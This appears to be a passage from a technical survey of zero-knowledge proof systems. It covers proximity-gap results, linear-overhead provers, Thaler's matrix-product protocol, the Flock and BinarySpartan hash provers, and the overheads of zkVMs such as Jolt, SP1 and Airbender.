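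In November 2025, six papers on the subject appeared within a week. Three of them disproved the conjecture that the property holds all the way to capacity. Crites and Stewart (2025), in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, refuted three versions of the conjecture. Systems built on the protocols FRI, DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR had depended on these versions for their security or efficiency. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) concluded, in the words of their title, that *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured*.

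The practical effect was modest. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, a post by a company that audits such systems, estimates that moving to the nearest parameters that nobody has refuted makes proofs 2–3% larger and checking 2–3% slower. Moving to the proven region roughly doubles both because, as the table shows, the Johnson bound needs twice as many queries as capacity at every rate. zkSecurity expects the prover's time to stay about the same in either case, because it depends mainly on 1/ρ.

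That holds for a single proof whose size can increase. If proof size is capped, as it is for Ethereum, the prover cannot simply add queries. To move from the capacity assumption to the Johnson bound while keeping 50 queries, it has to lower the rate from 1/4 to 1/16, which makes the encoded data four times as large. With recursion, the next prover also has to prove all the additional hashes, so some of the verifier's extra work becomes work for the prover.

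*soundcalc* offers only the two proven limits, so teams that report their security with it can no longer count bits of security that rest on conjectures. Kadianakis still considers Ethereum's security and size targets reachable because of more compact commitment schemes, such as WHIR, and better-organized recursion. Khovratovich and colleagues have since moved the deadline for 128-bit security to early December 2026. They also want a security argument for the zkVM as a whole, because parts that are each sound may still be combined in an unsound way.

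Finding a proof for the region between the Johnson bound and the new limits may take a long time. Crites and Stewart showed that a sufficiently strong result there would also solve the classical problem of *list decoding*, which involves determining how many valid encodings can lie near a given word. Researchers have proved stronger results for other codes. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) covers Reed–Solomon codes with randomly chosen evaluation points, and *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) covers a variant that bundles neighbouring values. Random points don't help today's provers much, though, because fast Fourier transforms need regularly spaced ones.

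The Ethereum Foundation has set up a prize for settling the remaining questions. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys these questions. In August, the foundation added a public contest, described in *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026). Participants use their own AI agents to try to raise the proven security of one specific Reed–Solomon problem to 128 bits, and the proof-checking program Lean verifies every submission.

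### Constant overhead in theory

Ron-Zewi and Rothblum (2021) showed in *Proving as Fast as Computing* that a prover can do its job with only a fixed multiple of the original work, however long the computation, if both tasks are measured in *Boolean circuits*, networks of simple gates such as AND and XOR.

Their theorem assumes a hash function that a circuit of linear size can compute and for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. For every Boolean circuit of size S, there is then an interactive proof system with these properties:

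- The prover is itself a Boolean circuit of size O(S), that is, at most c·S for some constant c.
- The two parties exchange O(log S) rounds of messages, whose total length grows only polynomially in log S and the security parameter.
- A computationally bounded cheater succeeds with at most a constant probability, which the designer can make as small as desired.

The verifier either does work proportional to S, or does a similar amount of work in advance to prepare for the circuit and keeps the results secret from the prover.

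Earlier provers of linear size worked only for arithmetic in large fields. *Zero-Knowledge IOPs with Linear-Time Prover and Polylogarithmic-Time Verifier*, for example, requires a field with roughly as many elements as the circuit has gates, or more, and it left the Boolean case open. Simulating single bits in such a field takes more work as the field grows, so the overhead for Boolean circuits still increased with the circuit size S.

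A later paper shows most clearly how to escape this. In the ordinary sum-check protocol, each of the log₂ n rounds can go wrong with a probability of about one over the field size. The field must therefore grow with n, which makes every multiplication more expensive. Athamnah, Ron-Zewi and Rothblum (2025), in *Linear Prover IOPs in Log Star Rounds*, start with a tiny field and enlarge it after each round, while the list of numbers gets shorter. Round i has about n/2^i numbers left and uses a field of about 2^i elements. If a multiplication there takes i² bit operations, as with the school method, the total is

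n × (1/2 + 4/4 + 9/8 + 16/16 + …) = 6n.

The error probabilities shrink just as quickly, so their sum stays below a constant. The prover also needs an encoding that takes only linear time. Polynomial encodings take longer, but sum-check relies on one of their properties: multiplying two of them value by value gives another valid encoding of a related kind. No known linear-time encoding has this property. Athamnah and colleagues therefore commit with a fast code and use a separate protocol to prove claims about the polynomials.

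Their protocol also needs far fewer rounds. It takes log* S plus a constant, where log* S is the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from S, before the result is 1 or less. For any circuit that could physically exist, log* S is at most 5. Fewer rounds help on GPUs, which are fast only when they can do many things at once, because each round has to wait for the one before. The result covers circuits with much repeated structure, such as many copies of one small circuit side by side or in sequence.

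### Why a constant factor is not yet a small one

The theorems guarantee that some constant c exists but don't give its value. They also allow a cheating prover to succeed with constant probability, and a protocol that a cheater can fool half the time is useless. Repeating the protocol 100 times reduces that probability from 1/2 to 2^−100 but multiplies the prover's work by 100.

Holmgren and Rothblum, in *Faster Sounder Succinct Arguments and IOPs*, found a more efficient method for circuits with repeated structure. For λ bits of security, they split the claim into roughly λ smaller claims, up to a constant factor, each about 1/λ as large. An extra encoding ensures that if the original claim is false, a constant fraction of the smaller ones are false too. The verifier tests every smaller claim with a constant chance of error, so a cheating prover must escape detection on every false one.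 Together, these tests take about as much work as one test of the original claim. Including the encoding, the total overhead is some power of log λ, written polylog(λ), instead of λ.

Even this may not help at practical sizes. For λ = 100, the square of log₂ λ is about 44, but its cube is about 293, which is worse than plain repetition. It is still open whether a prover of size O(S) plus a term that depends only on λ can reach 2^−λ. Holmgren and Rothblum call this the field's "holy-grail".

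A prover's overhead is larger when measured in processor instructions than in gates. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes a processor one instruction but takes a Boolean circuit about 150 gates, so a prover with an overhead of c per gate needs about 150c bit operations for that one instruction. The prover can reduce this to about 2.3c instructions per addition, but only if the program runs many copies of the same computation. It then packs one bit from each of 64 copies into a machine word and processes them together.

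Programs with memory and branches are not circuits, and Ron-Zewi and Rothblum note that simulating one model of computation in another typically adds at least a logarithmic factor, which would be about 30 for a billion steps. Even describing a general circuit of size S takes about S log S bits, because the description has to list which gates feed each gate. In comments on Ron-Zewi and Rothblum, the complexity theorist Oded Goldreich explains that the result can therefore apply only to a prover built for one particular circuit. A universal prover that reads the circuit as input would exceed the linear bound just by reading it.

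Still, the theory has begun to influence working systems. Flock, a prototype by Rothblum and two colleagues, builds on it to prove that large batches of hashes were computed correctly. Generating the proof takes roughly 170 to 245 times as long as computing the hashes natively.

An honest prover generally has to run the program, so its overhead cannot be much below 1. None of the three theoretical papers reports a stronger lower bound. Their results show that, for Boolean circuits with a constant chance of error, no lower bound on the overhead can grow with the length of the computation. Ron-Zewi and Rothblum do give a limit for the *verifier*, which for general circuits must at some point do work proportional to the circuit's size. This is because changing a few gates can change what the whole circuit computes, and a verifier that never read those gates would not detect the change.

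## Cheaper proofs for matrix multiplication and hashing

A proof system built for one kind of computation can skip much of the work that general systems do. For the product of two large matrices, proving adds well under one per cent to the work of the computation, at least in the most favourable setting. For large batches of standard hashes, proving takes a few hundred times as much work as computing the hashes.

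### Checking a matrix product

Multiplying two n × n matrices A and B by the school method takes n³ multiplications. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found that a verifier can check a claimed product C with about 3n² multiplications. The verifier picks a random vector x, computes Bx and then A(Bx), and compares the result with Cx. Each of these three matrix-vector products takes n² multiplications.

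For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), with all arithmetic modulo 97. Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). For x = (10, 3), both A(Bx) and Cx equal (62, 95). If the prover claims 51 instead of 50, Cx becomes (62, 1) and the verifier rejects the claim. A wrong product passes only if the errors in each row cancel when multiplied by x. For a random x over a field of q elements, the probability of this is at most 1/q.

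In Freivalds' check, the prover only sends the answer, so its overhead is exactly 1. But the verifier needs the whole product matrix C, which becomes impractical when the product is just one step in a longer computation. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) gives the example of squaring a matrix repeatedly. The prover would have to send every intermediate matrix. If the matrix describes a network with a million nodes, each intermediate matrix has 10^12 entries and takes up terabytes.

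### From one identity to a proof

Thaler's own protocol avoids sending the intermediate matrices. If n = 4,096, each row and column number can be written as 12 binary digits, so a matrix is a function of 24 digits. Its *extension* accepts any field element in place of each digit and is linear in each one, like the extension of f in the earlier sum-check example. In the 2 × 2 example, "row 10" of A is row 0 plus 10 times the difference between the rows, or (1, 2) + 10·(2, 2) = (21, 22).

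By the definition of matrix multiplication, C(i, j) is the sum of A(i, k)·B(k, j) over all k. The protocol relies on the fact that this still holds for the extensions:

C(r₁, r₂) = Σₖ A(r₁, k)·B(k, r₂).

Here r₁ and r₂ are lists of 12 arbitrary field elements, and k runs over the 4,096 ordinary indices. The identity holds because both sides are linear in each element of r₁ and r₂ when the others are fixed, both sides agree at all ordinary entries, and only one function with this linearity can match a given set of entries. The left side is linear in each element by the definition of an extension. On the right side, changing one element of r₁ changes every A(r₁, k) linearly, so the sum also changes linearly. The same is true of r₂ and B.

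The protocol then has four steps:

1. The prover sends C. The verifier picks r₁ and r₂ at random and computes C(r₁, r₂) from the matrix it received.
2. The prover computes row r₁ of A and column r₂ of B, which are two lists of 4,096 numbers.
3. The prover and verifier run the sum-check protocol on the products of these two lists. After 12 rounds, the claim about the sum has become a claim about A(r₁, r₃)·B(r₃, r₂), where r₃ contains the verifier's 12 random choices.
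4. The verifier computes these two values from A and B and multiplies them.

In the small example, let r₁ = 10 and r₂ = 2. The verifier computes C(10, 2) = 54. The prover gets the row (21, 22) and the column (7, 9), and 21·7 + 22·9 = 345, which is 54 modulo 97. The prover then sends the polynomial p(x) = 2x² + 49x + 50, which equals (21 + x)(7 + 2x) modulo 97. The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 54 modulo 97 and picks r₃ = 4, so the remaining claim is p(4) = 84. The verifier then computes A(10, 4) = 25 and B(4, 2) = 15 from the original matrices, and their product is 375, which is 84 modulo 97.

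Nearly all the prover's extra work is in step 2. To reach row r₁, the prover replaces one binary digit at a time with a field element, halving the matrix each time. The first halving takes n²/2 multiplications, the next n²/4, and all 12 together take just under n², or 1.7 × 10^7. Computing column r₂ takes the same number. The sum-check itself adds only about 20,000, because the lists are short. The whole proof therefore takes about 3.4 × 10^7 multiplications, compared with 6.9 × 10^10 for the product, so the overhead counted this way is a factor of 1.0005.

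The prover can compute C with any algorithm. Strassen's fast algorithm, applied recursively down to single entries, needs about 1.4 × 10^10 multiplications for matrices of this size, which is still 400 times as many as the proof requires.

### What Thaler measured

Thaler's implementations of several protocols show how much time each degree of specialisation saves. For 512 × 512 matrices, the CMT prover took more than two and a half hours. A protocol for regular circuits took 38 seconds, about 25 times as long as an ordinary multiplication program. A shortcut for the part of the circuit that adds up the products reduced this to 23 seconds.

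All three still had to evaluate a circuit with a gate for every single multiplication. At n = 4,096, storing those gate values at 8 bytes each would take 550 gigabytes, while one of the matrices takes 134 megabytes. The protocol derived above needs no circuit, and Thaler timed it on larger matrices:

| Matrix width | Product, 64-bit integers | Product, finite field | Extra time for the proof | Verifier's time |
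|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.17 s | 9.11 s | 0.03 s | 0.67 s |
| 2,048 | 18.23 s | 73.65 s | 0.13 s | 2.89 s |

At the larger size, the proof adds 0.2% to the multiplication time for field arithmetic and 0.7% for integers. But Thaler's multiplication program was simple. With a library ten times as fast, the same 0.13 seconds would add about 7% to the integer time, and the verifier would take longer to check the product than the library took to compute it.

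### The conditions

The identity holds only for exact arithmetic in a finite field. Floating-point numbers are rounded after each operation, so the two sides would differ slightly even for an honest prover. Whole numbers work if the field is large enough to hold the results. Thaler used the integers modulo 2^61 − 1, where entries above 2^26 can overflow in a 512 × 512 product. With smaller entries, the prover can multiply ordinary integers at full speed, because the result is the same in the field. Otherwise it must compute the whole product in field arithmetic, which took four times as long in Thaler's tests and added far more time than the proof did.

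The size of the field also limits security. At n = 4,096, a cheating prover has at most a 24/q chance of getting past the first random point and at most a 24/q chance of getting past the sum-check, for a total of at most about 2^−55. This is good enough for a live exchange with a verifier. In a non-interactive proof, a cheater can try new messages in private until one works, so the challenges have to come from a much larger field.

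Step 4 assumes that the verifier has A and B. If it has only commitments to them, someone must first compute those commitments, and the prover must open them at the random points. With the illustrative figures from the previous section (5 cycles per field multiplication and 500 per hash), committing to one value takes about 4,300 cycles. The three matrices have 50 million entries in total, so committing to all of them takes 2.2 × 10^11 cycles, compared with 3.4 × 10^11 for the product itself. This raises the overhead from 1.0005 to about 1.6. Hashing many entries at once reduces the overhead, and a matrix that stays the same from one proof to the next needs only one commitment. The verifier also needs a reason to trust that each commitment contains the right matrix, since the proof applies to whatever matrix was committed.

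When the verifier has all three matrices, Freivalds' check is simpler and requires no extra work from the prover. The sum-check protocol is more useful for chains of products. Its last step leaves claims about single values of A and B, and if A is the product of two other matrices, the same protocol can prove the claim about A. The prover doesn't have to send or commit to the intermediate matrices, and each product in the chain adds only a few hundred bytes to the proof. Systems that prove the output of neural networks use the protocol this way.

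Thaler's second benchmark, which counts the nonzero entries in a list of about a million, shows how much the reduction in overhead depends on the problem. An ordinary program took less than 0.01 seconds, while the prover for regular circuits took 17 seconds, more than 1,700 times as long. The slow part is comparing each number with zero. Arithmetic circuits handle this as poorly as they handled Zaatar's less-than comparisons, and they handle cryptographic hash functions even worse.

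### Flock: proving hashes bit by bit

*Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) describes a prover for large batches of computations of three standard hash functions: SHA-256, Keccak (the basis of SHA-3) and BLAKE3. The prover works on Boolean circuits over a binary field, and each proof covers many runs of the same circuit.

Keccak shows why this helps. It scrambles 1,600 bits in 24 rounds, and the only step in each round that is more than XOR and moving bits around computes

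out = a XOR ((NOT b) AND c).

In the binary field, XOR is addition and NOT b is 1 + b, so this becomes one constraint, (1 + b)·c = out + a. The bits a, b and c are each the XOR of 11 bits from the previous round, but these XORs add no constraints. Flock uses a format called *R1CS* (rank-1 constraint system), in which every constraint has the form "sum times sum equals sum", so the prover can write the XORs directly into the sums without proving them separately or committing to their results. The whole permutation needs 1,600 × 24 = 38,400 such constraints, one for each AND.

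The prover then uses a *zerocheck* to prove that the AND holds at every position of three very long lists of bits, and a *lincheck* to prove that these lists are the prescribed XORs of the committed bits. Both checks use the sum-check protocol, with challenges from a field of 2^128 elements.

Committing to single bits used to multiply the data by 128, because the commitment needs large field elements and each one stored only one bit. Diamond and Posen (2023), of the company Irreducible, designed a commitment for binary fields that avoids this waste, as part of their system Binius. Flock uses a later technique from the same line of work, *ring-switching*. The prover packs 128 bits into each field element, commits to the packed elements, and uses another sum-check to turn claims about the bits into claims about the elements.

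Repeating one circuit mostly helps the verifier, whose preparation depends on the size of a single copy, as in Giraffe. Thaler's paper already described a protocol of this kind. Rothblum explains that batching in Flock also removes the need for the computationally heavy arguments that other systems use to connect distant parts of a computation and to check memory. The prover can also link runs by showing that the output of one hash is the input of another, which covers long messages and paths through a Merkle tree.

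### How close to native?

Bünz and colleagues measured Flock on one core of an Apple M4 Max, a laptop processor. The table combines their rates, as Rothblum reports them, with the batch sizes in Fractalyze's *flock-zorch*, an independent GPU version of the prover. The batch sizes show how many bits the prover sets aside for each hash.

| Hash function | Proved per second, one core | Bits per hash | Bits per second | Overhead (in time) |
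|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLAKE3 | 82,100 | 16,400 | 1.35 billion | under 250 |
| SHA-256 | 42,100 | 32,800 | 1.38 billion | about 170 |
| Keccak | 30,700 | 43,700 | 1.34 billion | about 245 |

The prover handles about 1.35 billion bits per second whichever hash it proves, so the difference in overhead between SHA-256 and Keccak must come mostly from how efficiently an ordinary processor computes them.

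Rothblum cautions that the baseline does not use the M4's dedicated instructions for SHA-256 and SHA-3, and that it hashes one input at a time, which makes it harder to use the processor's vector instructions. Flock's fast code uses vector instructions, so the comparison favours the prover here.

The first caveat matters a great deal for SHA-256. In CryptoHives' *macOS Arm64 Apple M4 Hash Benchmarks*, a library hashed 128 KiB on an Apple M4 in 321 microseconds without the dedicated instructions and in 44 with them. The faster time is about 46 million compressions a second (a compression processes one 64-byte block), or 1,100 times Flock's rate. Apple's own library was about 12% faster still, which raises the ratio to over 1,200. The two benchmarks come from different sources and different versions of the chip, so these ratios are rough estimates.

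Rothblum argues that the special instructions speed up only these functions, not other Boolean computations. That makes 170 a reasonable estimate for Boolean computation in general. But someone who already hashes data on such a laptop and wants to add proofs would face an overhead of more than 1,000.

Even so, Flock's absolute speed is useful. The recursive prover in the previous section's example had to prove 12,500 hashes for every proof it merged. Flock would prove that many SHA-256 hashes in about 0.3 seconds on one core.

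### BinarySpartan and the comparison with other provers

Srinath Setty, who had worked on Pepper and Zaatar, published a competing prover in August 2026. *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) adapts his earlier proof system Spartan to binary fields, using ring-switching and an existing commitment scheme that Flock also uses. On the M4 Max's 12 performance cores, the September revision proves 872,000 BLAKE3 hashes, 401,000 SHA-256 hashes or 287,000 Keccak permutations a second.

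Setty reports that these rates match or exceed Flock's best on all three functions. Flock also needs 1.9 times as much memory to reach its best rate on BLAKE3, and 5.3 times as much on Keccak. The other comparisons, at similar security levels, are with:

- Plonky3, which works over prime fields: BinarySpartan is 16 to 38 times faster.
- Binius64, Irreducible's successor to Binius: 6 to 16 times faster.
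- Hashcaster, which proves only Keccak: 4 times faster.

Bünz and colleagues had also found Flock more than 9 times faster than Binius64 on SHA-256, so two competing teams agree on the rough size of the gap. Binius was itself specialized for hashing. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) had already reported a 106-fold speedup over Binius on Keccak, also by proving many copies of a Boolean circuit at once.

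Setty does not report an overhead relative to native execution. His SHA-256 rate comes to 33,400 per core, which would be a little over 200 times slower than Flock's baseline. This estimate is rough because cores usually run more slowly when all of them are busy.

BinarySpartan contains few new ideas, which Setty presents as a strength. According to the August version of *BinarySpartan* (2026), all but one of its optimizations of Spartan and sum-check came from work on large prime fields. The exception comes from Binius64 and relies on the prover's data still being bits in the early rounds of the sum-check. Eight bits have only 256 possible values, so the prover can look up results in a table instead of computing them. The August version proved 255,000 SHA-256 hashes a second, and the September revision is 57% faster. With improvements of that size within weeks, none of these rankings is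 likely to last.

All these rates depend on large batches. On an Ethereum Foundation benchmark, BinarySpartan took 6.2 milliseconds to prove the SHA-256 hash of a single 2 KiB message, and Flock took about four times as long. The hash requires only 33 compressions, which BinarySpartan would prove in less than 0.1 milliseconds at its peak rate. If the benchmark ran on similar hardware, the overhead for a single short message is well over 1,000 even against the slow baseline.

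Batch size matters even more on GPUs. Fractalyze found that an RTX 5090 took nearly twice as long as a desktop processor to prove 49 Keccak permutations, but was 17 times faster with 49,152. The 17-fold speedup may overstate the GPU's advantage, because Flock's vector code runs only on ARM chips and the desktop processor couldn't use it. The GPU proved about 211,000 BLAKE3 compressions a second, roughly a third of what Bünz and colleagues got from ten cores of the laptop.

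### What these provers give up

The matrix protocol proves only matrix products. If a program compares or rounds numbers between two products, those steps need a separate proof. Flock can prove any Boolean circuit in principle, but it has to be the same circuit every time, and ordinary programs do not have a fixed circuit.

One problem is branching. If a program continues with u when a bit c is 1 and with v when it is 0, a circuit has to compute both and select one with the formula c·u + (1 − c)·v, so the prover also does the work for the branch that the program never took. Likewise, if a loop usually ends after ten passes but may need a thousand, the circuit has to include all thousand.

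Memory is even harder to handle because a program may read from an address it has just computed, which isn't known when the circuit is built. Selecting one of a million cells takes about a million of these selections for every read. zkVMs instead use a separate memory argument, which Flock leaves out.

Rothblum does not yet recommend Flock for production, but he hopes to bring its ideas into SP1, Succinct's zkVM. In a zkVM, a fast hash prover would speed up only the hashing part of each program's proof. If 99% of a program's native work is hashing with an overhead of 200, and the remaining 1% is general code with an overhead of 100,000, the overall overhead is about 1,200. More than 80% of the prover's work then goes into the general code.

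## zkVMs: proving any program

A zkVM uses a circuit that describes a processor, so a new program doesn't need a new circuit. Every step of a program is a step of that same processor, whichever branch the program takes and however often it loops. TinyRAM already worked this way. According to Jolt's maker, that zkVM now takes between 10,000 and 30,000 processor cycles to prove one instruction, while typical zkVMs took about a million in 2025.

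### From source code to constraints

The developer writes in an ordinary language such as Rust or C++ and compiles the program for the zkVM's processor. zkSecurity lists RISC Zero, SP1 and Jolt as zkVMs for RISC-V, an open instruction set whose basic version has about 40 instructions. The compiler turns anything more complex into a sequence of these. RISC Zero and SP1 have no floating-point instructions, for example, so a program has to imitate each floating-point operation with many integer ones. Register width also affects how many cycles a program takes. Georghiades, Milson and Thaler report in *64-bit proving for Jolt, without a slowdown* that multiplying 256-bit numbers takes one-sixth as many cycles with 64-bit registers as with 32-bit ones.

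The proof covers only the compiled instructions. If the compiler mistranslates the source code, the prover can make a valid proof of the wrong program. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) studies this risk in SP1 and Jolt, which both rely on the LLVM compiler framework.

Next, the zkVM runs the program in an emulator and records each instruction, the registers it used and the result. Even running the program without a proof is slow. Axiom, the company behind the zkVM OpenVM, gives a speed of 150 million cycles a second, a twentieth of the speed of a 3 GHz processor. Once GPUs do the proving, recording takes a noticeable share of the time. Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance*, tested 58 programs without compiler optimisations. On average, SP1 took 1.7 seconds to run and record a program and 8.9 seconds to prove it. RISC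 Zero took 4.5 seconds and 61 seconds. *ZK-Tracer* (2026) proposes a dedicated chip for the recording step and evaluates the design in simulation.

The prover then has to show, for every recorded step, that the processor fetched the right instruction, computed the right result and moved to the right place in the program. Most zkVMs split values into bytes because their fields are small. One 64-bit value then takes eight field elements, and the prover has to commit to each one and show that it is a byte. Large multiplications are especially slow, since even the product of two 16-bit numbers can overflow a 31-bit field.

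Jolt uses a field large enough to hold 64-bit values and treats each instruction as a lookup. A table of 64-bit XOR results for every pair of inputs would have 2^128 rows, far too many to store. But the table's extension, in the sense of Thaler's matrix protocol, is just the sum of a + b − 2ab over the 64 pairs of bits, weighted by powers of two. The verifier can evaluate it at a random point with little more than a hundred multiplications, so nobody has to build the table.

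### Every read must return the last write

A program may write a value to memory and read it back a million steps later, and a cheating prover could claim that it read something else. One common defence treats each access as an exchange. The access removes the previous record for that address and adds a new one, where a record consists of an address, a value and a time. In this example, address 5 initially contains 0:

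| Time | Event | Record removed | Record added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | none | (5, 0, 0) |
| 1 | write 7 | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 7, 1) |
| 2 | read, returns 7 | (5, 7, 1) | (5, 7, 2) |
| 3 | end | (5, 7, 2) | none |

In an honest run, the last two columns contain the same records. If the prover claims the read returned 8, it has to remove (5, 8, 1), which no earlier step added. The prover can compare the columns using a random challenge and sums of fractions, as it does for lookups.

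The prover must also show that every removed record is older than the access that removes it. Otherwise it could remove (5, 8, 2) at time 2 and add the same record back. The two would cancel, and the false read would go unnoticed.

Airbender, the zkVM of the blockchain project ZKsync, keeps its registers in this kind of memory. A typical instruction reads two registers and writes one, so it needs three memory accesses, with six records and three age checks. An ordinary processor reads and writes its registers as part of the instruction, without these records or checks.

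Taking the registers out of the memory argument can make the prover slower overall. In *Architecture-based Modifications for Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines*, Zhang and Archerman checked Jolt's registers with ordinary constraints instead. The memory proof became 20–30% faster, but the constraint proof became 350–400% slower, which outweighed the gain.

### Splitting a run and merging the proofs

Most zkVMs cut long runs into pieces to save memory. A piece is often about a million cycles long, or about four million in Airbender. One second of work on a 3 GHz processor makes roughly 3,000 of the smaller pieces or 700 of the larger ones.

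Memory contents must carry over from one piece to the next. RISC Zero loads memory in pages of 1 KB, and Gassmann and colleagues report that moving a page in or out takes about 1,130 cycles. Reading from a page already loaded takes one cycle. SP1 instead draws a single random challenge for all the pieces, so a record added in one piece can cancel against its removal in another. Succinct says this avoids the overhead of keeping memory in a Merkle tree.

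Recursion then merges the proofs. According to L2BEAT, a site that catalogues blockchain systems, Airbender merges them in pairs, using the zkVM itself to prove that each pair is valid. By ZKsync's own figures, Airbender running on one H100, a data-centre GPU, proves 21.8 million cycles a second before recursion and 8.5 million with it, so recursion takes about 60% of the total time.

Some users also want a final elliptic-curve proof under a kilobyte. Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems*, found that wrapping a zkVM's proof in one has a high proving overhead.

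### Thaler's stages

In 2025, Thaler put the overhead at close to a million and said it had not improved in about a year. His post for a16z crypto proposed stages for measuring progress. The speed stages exclude GPUs and hand-made precompiles, because these can speed up any proof system and so hide how efficient the system itself is.

| Stage | Maximum overhead | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Speed 1 | 100,000 | one processor thread; checking no slower than running the program |
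| Speed 2 | 10,000 | one thread; proof up to 256 KB, checked within 16 ms |
| Speed 3 | 1,000 | precompiles allowed if software generates and formally verifies them |
| Memory 1 | 100,000 | under 2 GB for runs of any length, with zero knowledge |
| Memory 2 | 100,000 | under 200 MB |

On a 3 GHz laptop, the three speed stages correspond to 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million RISC-V cycles per second per thread. Speed 2 also has an alternative test on programmable chips, for proof systems that are poorly suited to ordinary processors. Thaler expected a few zkVMs to reach Speed 1 and Memory 1 by the end of 2025 and Speed 2 within two years, though he thought Speed 2 might need new ideas. He also warned that fixing security bugs may slow provers down, and he considers a zkVM's speed figures tentative until its verifier has been formally verified.

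a16z crypto builds Jolt and invests in blockchain companies, so Thaler is not a neutral judge. His rules also suited Jolt, which had no precompiles when Succinct compared it with SP1 in 2024. Still, they measure what a developer with an unusual program would get.

### Checking Jolt's figures

In August 2025, a16z crypto announced that Jolt had reached Speed 1, with under 100,000 processor cycles of work for each RISC-V cycle. It reported just over 1 million RISC-V cycles a second on a 32-core processor but no clock speed. At an assumed 3 GHz, the overhead is

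32 cores × 3 billion cycles per second ÷ 1 million = 96,000.

This is just below the limit. At 3.5 GHz, the figure would be 112,000. The published laptop speed of 500,000 cycles a second also gives 96,000 for a machine with 12 cores at 4 GHz. Both tests used many cores, and coordinating them usually wastes some work, so a single thread may do slightly better.

The post also says that Jolt performs under 800 field multiplications per RISC-V cycle, which allows a second check. Jolt's field elements had 256 bits, or four machine words, and the usual method multiplies two of them with 36 word multiplications plus some additions. If that takes 50 to 100 processor cycles, 800 field multiplications take 40,000 to 80,000 cycles, so the two claims are consistent.

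A zkVM executes one instruction per cycle, while a modern processor often completes several. Thaler's stages don't account for this difference. If the processor averages three instructions per cycle, an overhead of 96,000 on his scale means that proving takes 288,000 times as many cycles as running the program natively.

Jolt has since become much faster. Two months later, Georghiades and colleagues reported a version with 64-bit instead of 32-bit registers that proved 1.5 million cycles a second on 32 cores, an overhead of 64,000 at 3 GHz. In September 2026, a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* presented a version that uses a lattice-based commitment scheme instead. It can work with 128-bit field elements, and multiplying two of them takes about 10 word multiplications instead of 36. On a MacBook, it proves over 2 million cycles a second with the CPU alone and over 10 million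 with the GPU.

The post puts the overhead at "roughly 10,000x". Counting only the CPU, that would be right for a machine with five 4 GHz cores. With 12 such cores, the overhead would be 24,000x. The post doesn't specify the MacBook model or whether the estimate refers to the CPU or the GPU.

Jolt probably hasn't reached Speed 2 in any case, because checking its proofs takes too long. *Benchmarks Report* (2026), by developers who work on private proofs for Ethereum users, tested 15 proof systems on an Apple M1 early in the year. Jolt's proofs were 83–87 KB, well within the limit, but took about 260 milliseconds to check. a16z crypto says that the new version makes the verifier two to three times faster, but checking a proof would still take around 100 milliseconds, six times the limit. The Quantum Insider's *a16z Crypto Rebuilds Jolt Proof System With Post-Quantum Security And Faster Performance*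 says that nobody appears to have independently verified the new results.

### The other zkVMs

Most other developers publish GPU figures. Axiom reports 19.4 million cycles a second for OpenVM 2.0 Beta, released in 2026. In 2025, ZKsync tested Airbender against two competitors, including a version of SP1 that Succinct has since replaced with SP1 Hypercube. According to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*, a GPU cluster running SP1 Hypercube proved an Ethereum block in 10.8 seconds, at over 600 million cycles per block.

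| zkVM | Million cycles per second | Hardware | Test program | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt (2026) | over 2 | MacBook processor | not stated | its maker |
| Jolt (2026) | over 10 | MacBook GPU | not stated | its maker |
| OpenVM 2.0 Beta (2026) | 19.4 | one RTX 5090 | CoreMark | its maker |
| Airbender (2025) | 21.8 (8.5 with recursion) | one H100 | Fibonacci | its maker |
| SP1 Turbo (2025) | 3.45 | one H100 | Fibonacci | a competitor |
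| RISC Zero (2025) | 1.1 | one H100 | Fibonacci | a competitor |
| SP1 Hypercube (2025) | about 56 | GPU cluster | Ethereum block | its maker |

ZisK is missing because its published results are for whole Ethereum blocks. One such result appears in BlockEden.xyz's *Cysic Venus Open-Sources the ZK Proving Stack Making Ethereum Real-Time Verification Economical* (2026), which describes a GPU prover built on ZisK.

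Only Jolt has a figure here that fits Thaler's stages, and by that figure it has reached Speed 1. The others may have reached it too, but a GPU's throughput doesn't measure how much work a single processor thread would need. In August 2025, a16z crypto, a competitor, estimated the others' overhead at around a million, and several of them have released new versions since.

The results in the table can't be ranked directly because they come from different programs and security levels. A Fibonacci program is a short loop that barely uses memory, while CoreMark imitates the varied work of small embedded processors. L2BEAT reports that Airbender's first release aimed for 81 bits of security, compared with the 128 that Jolt's new version targets.

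In the independent tests in *Benchmarks Report*, RISC Zero's proofs were 218 KB and took about 12.5 milliseconds to check, so they meet both of the Speed 2 limits on proofs. In the independent tests by Gassmann and colleagues, SP1 was about seven times faster than RISC Zero by average proving time but only twice as fast by the median, because a few long programs dominate the average.

Developers don't choose a zkVM on overhead alone. *Proving the Wrong Program* found 149 open-source projects in production that use SP1, 108 that use RISC Zero and 4 that use Jolt.

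### Precompiles and the dispute over them

A precompile can replace thousands of instructions with one set of constraints built for a single operation, such as SHA-256. Succinct designed SP1 around precompiles for common hash functions and signature schemes. It argues that blockchain programs spend most of their time on these operations, so the overhead of everything else matters little if proving them takes only slightly more work than it would with a custom circuit. It reports that precompiles cut RISC-V cycles by a factor of five to ten for many programs. Succinct's first Ethereum prover contained fewer than 2,000 lines of new code, and proving with it cost five to six times as much as with a rival's hand-built circuits.

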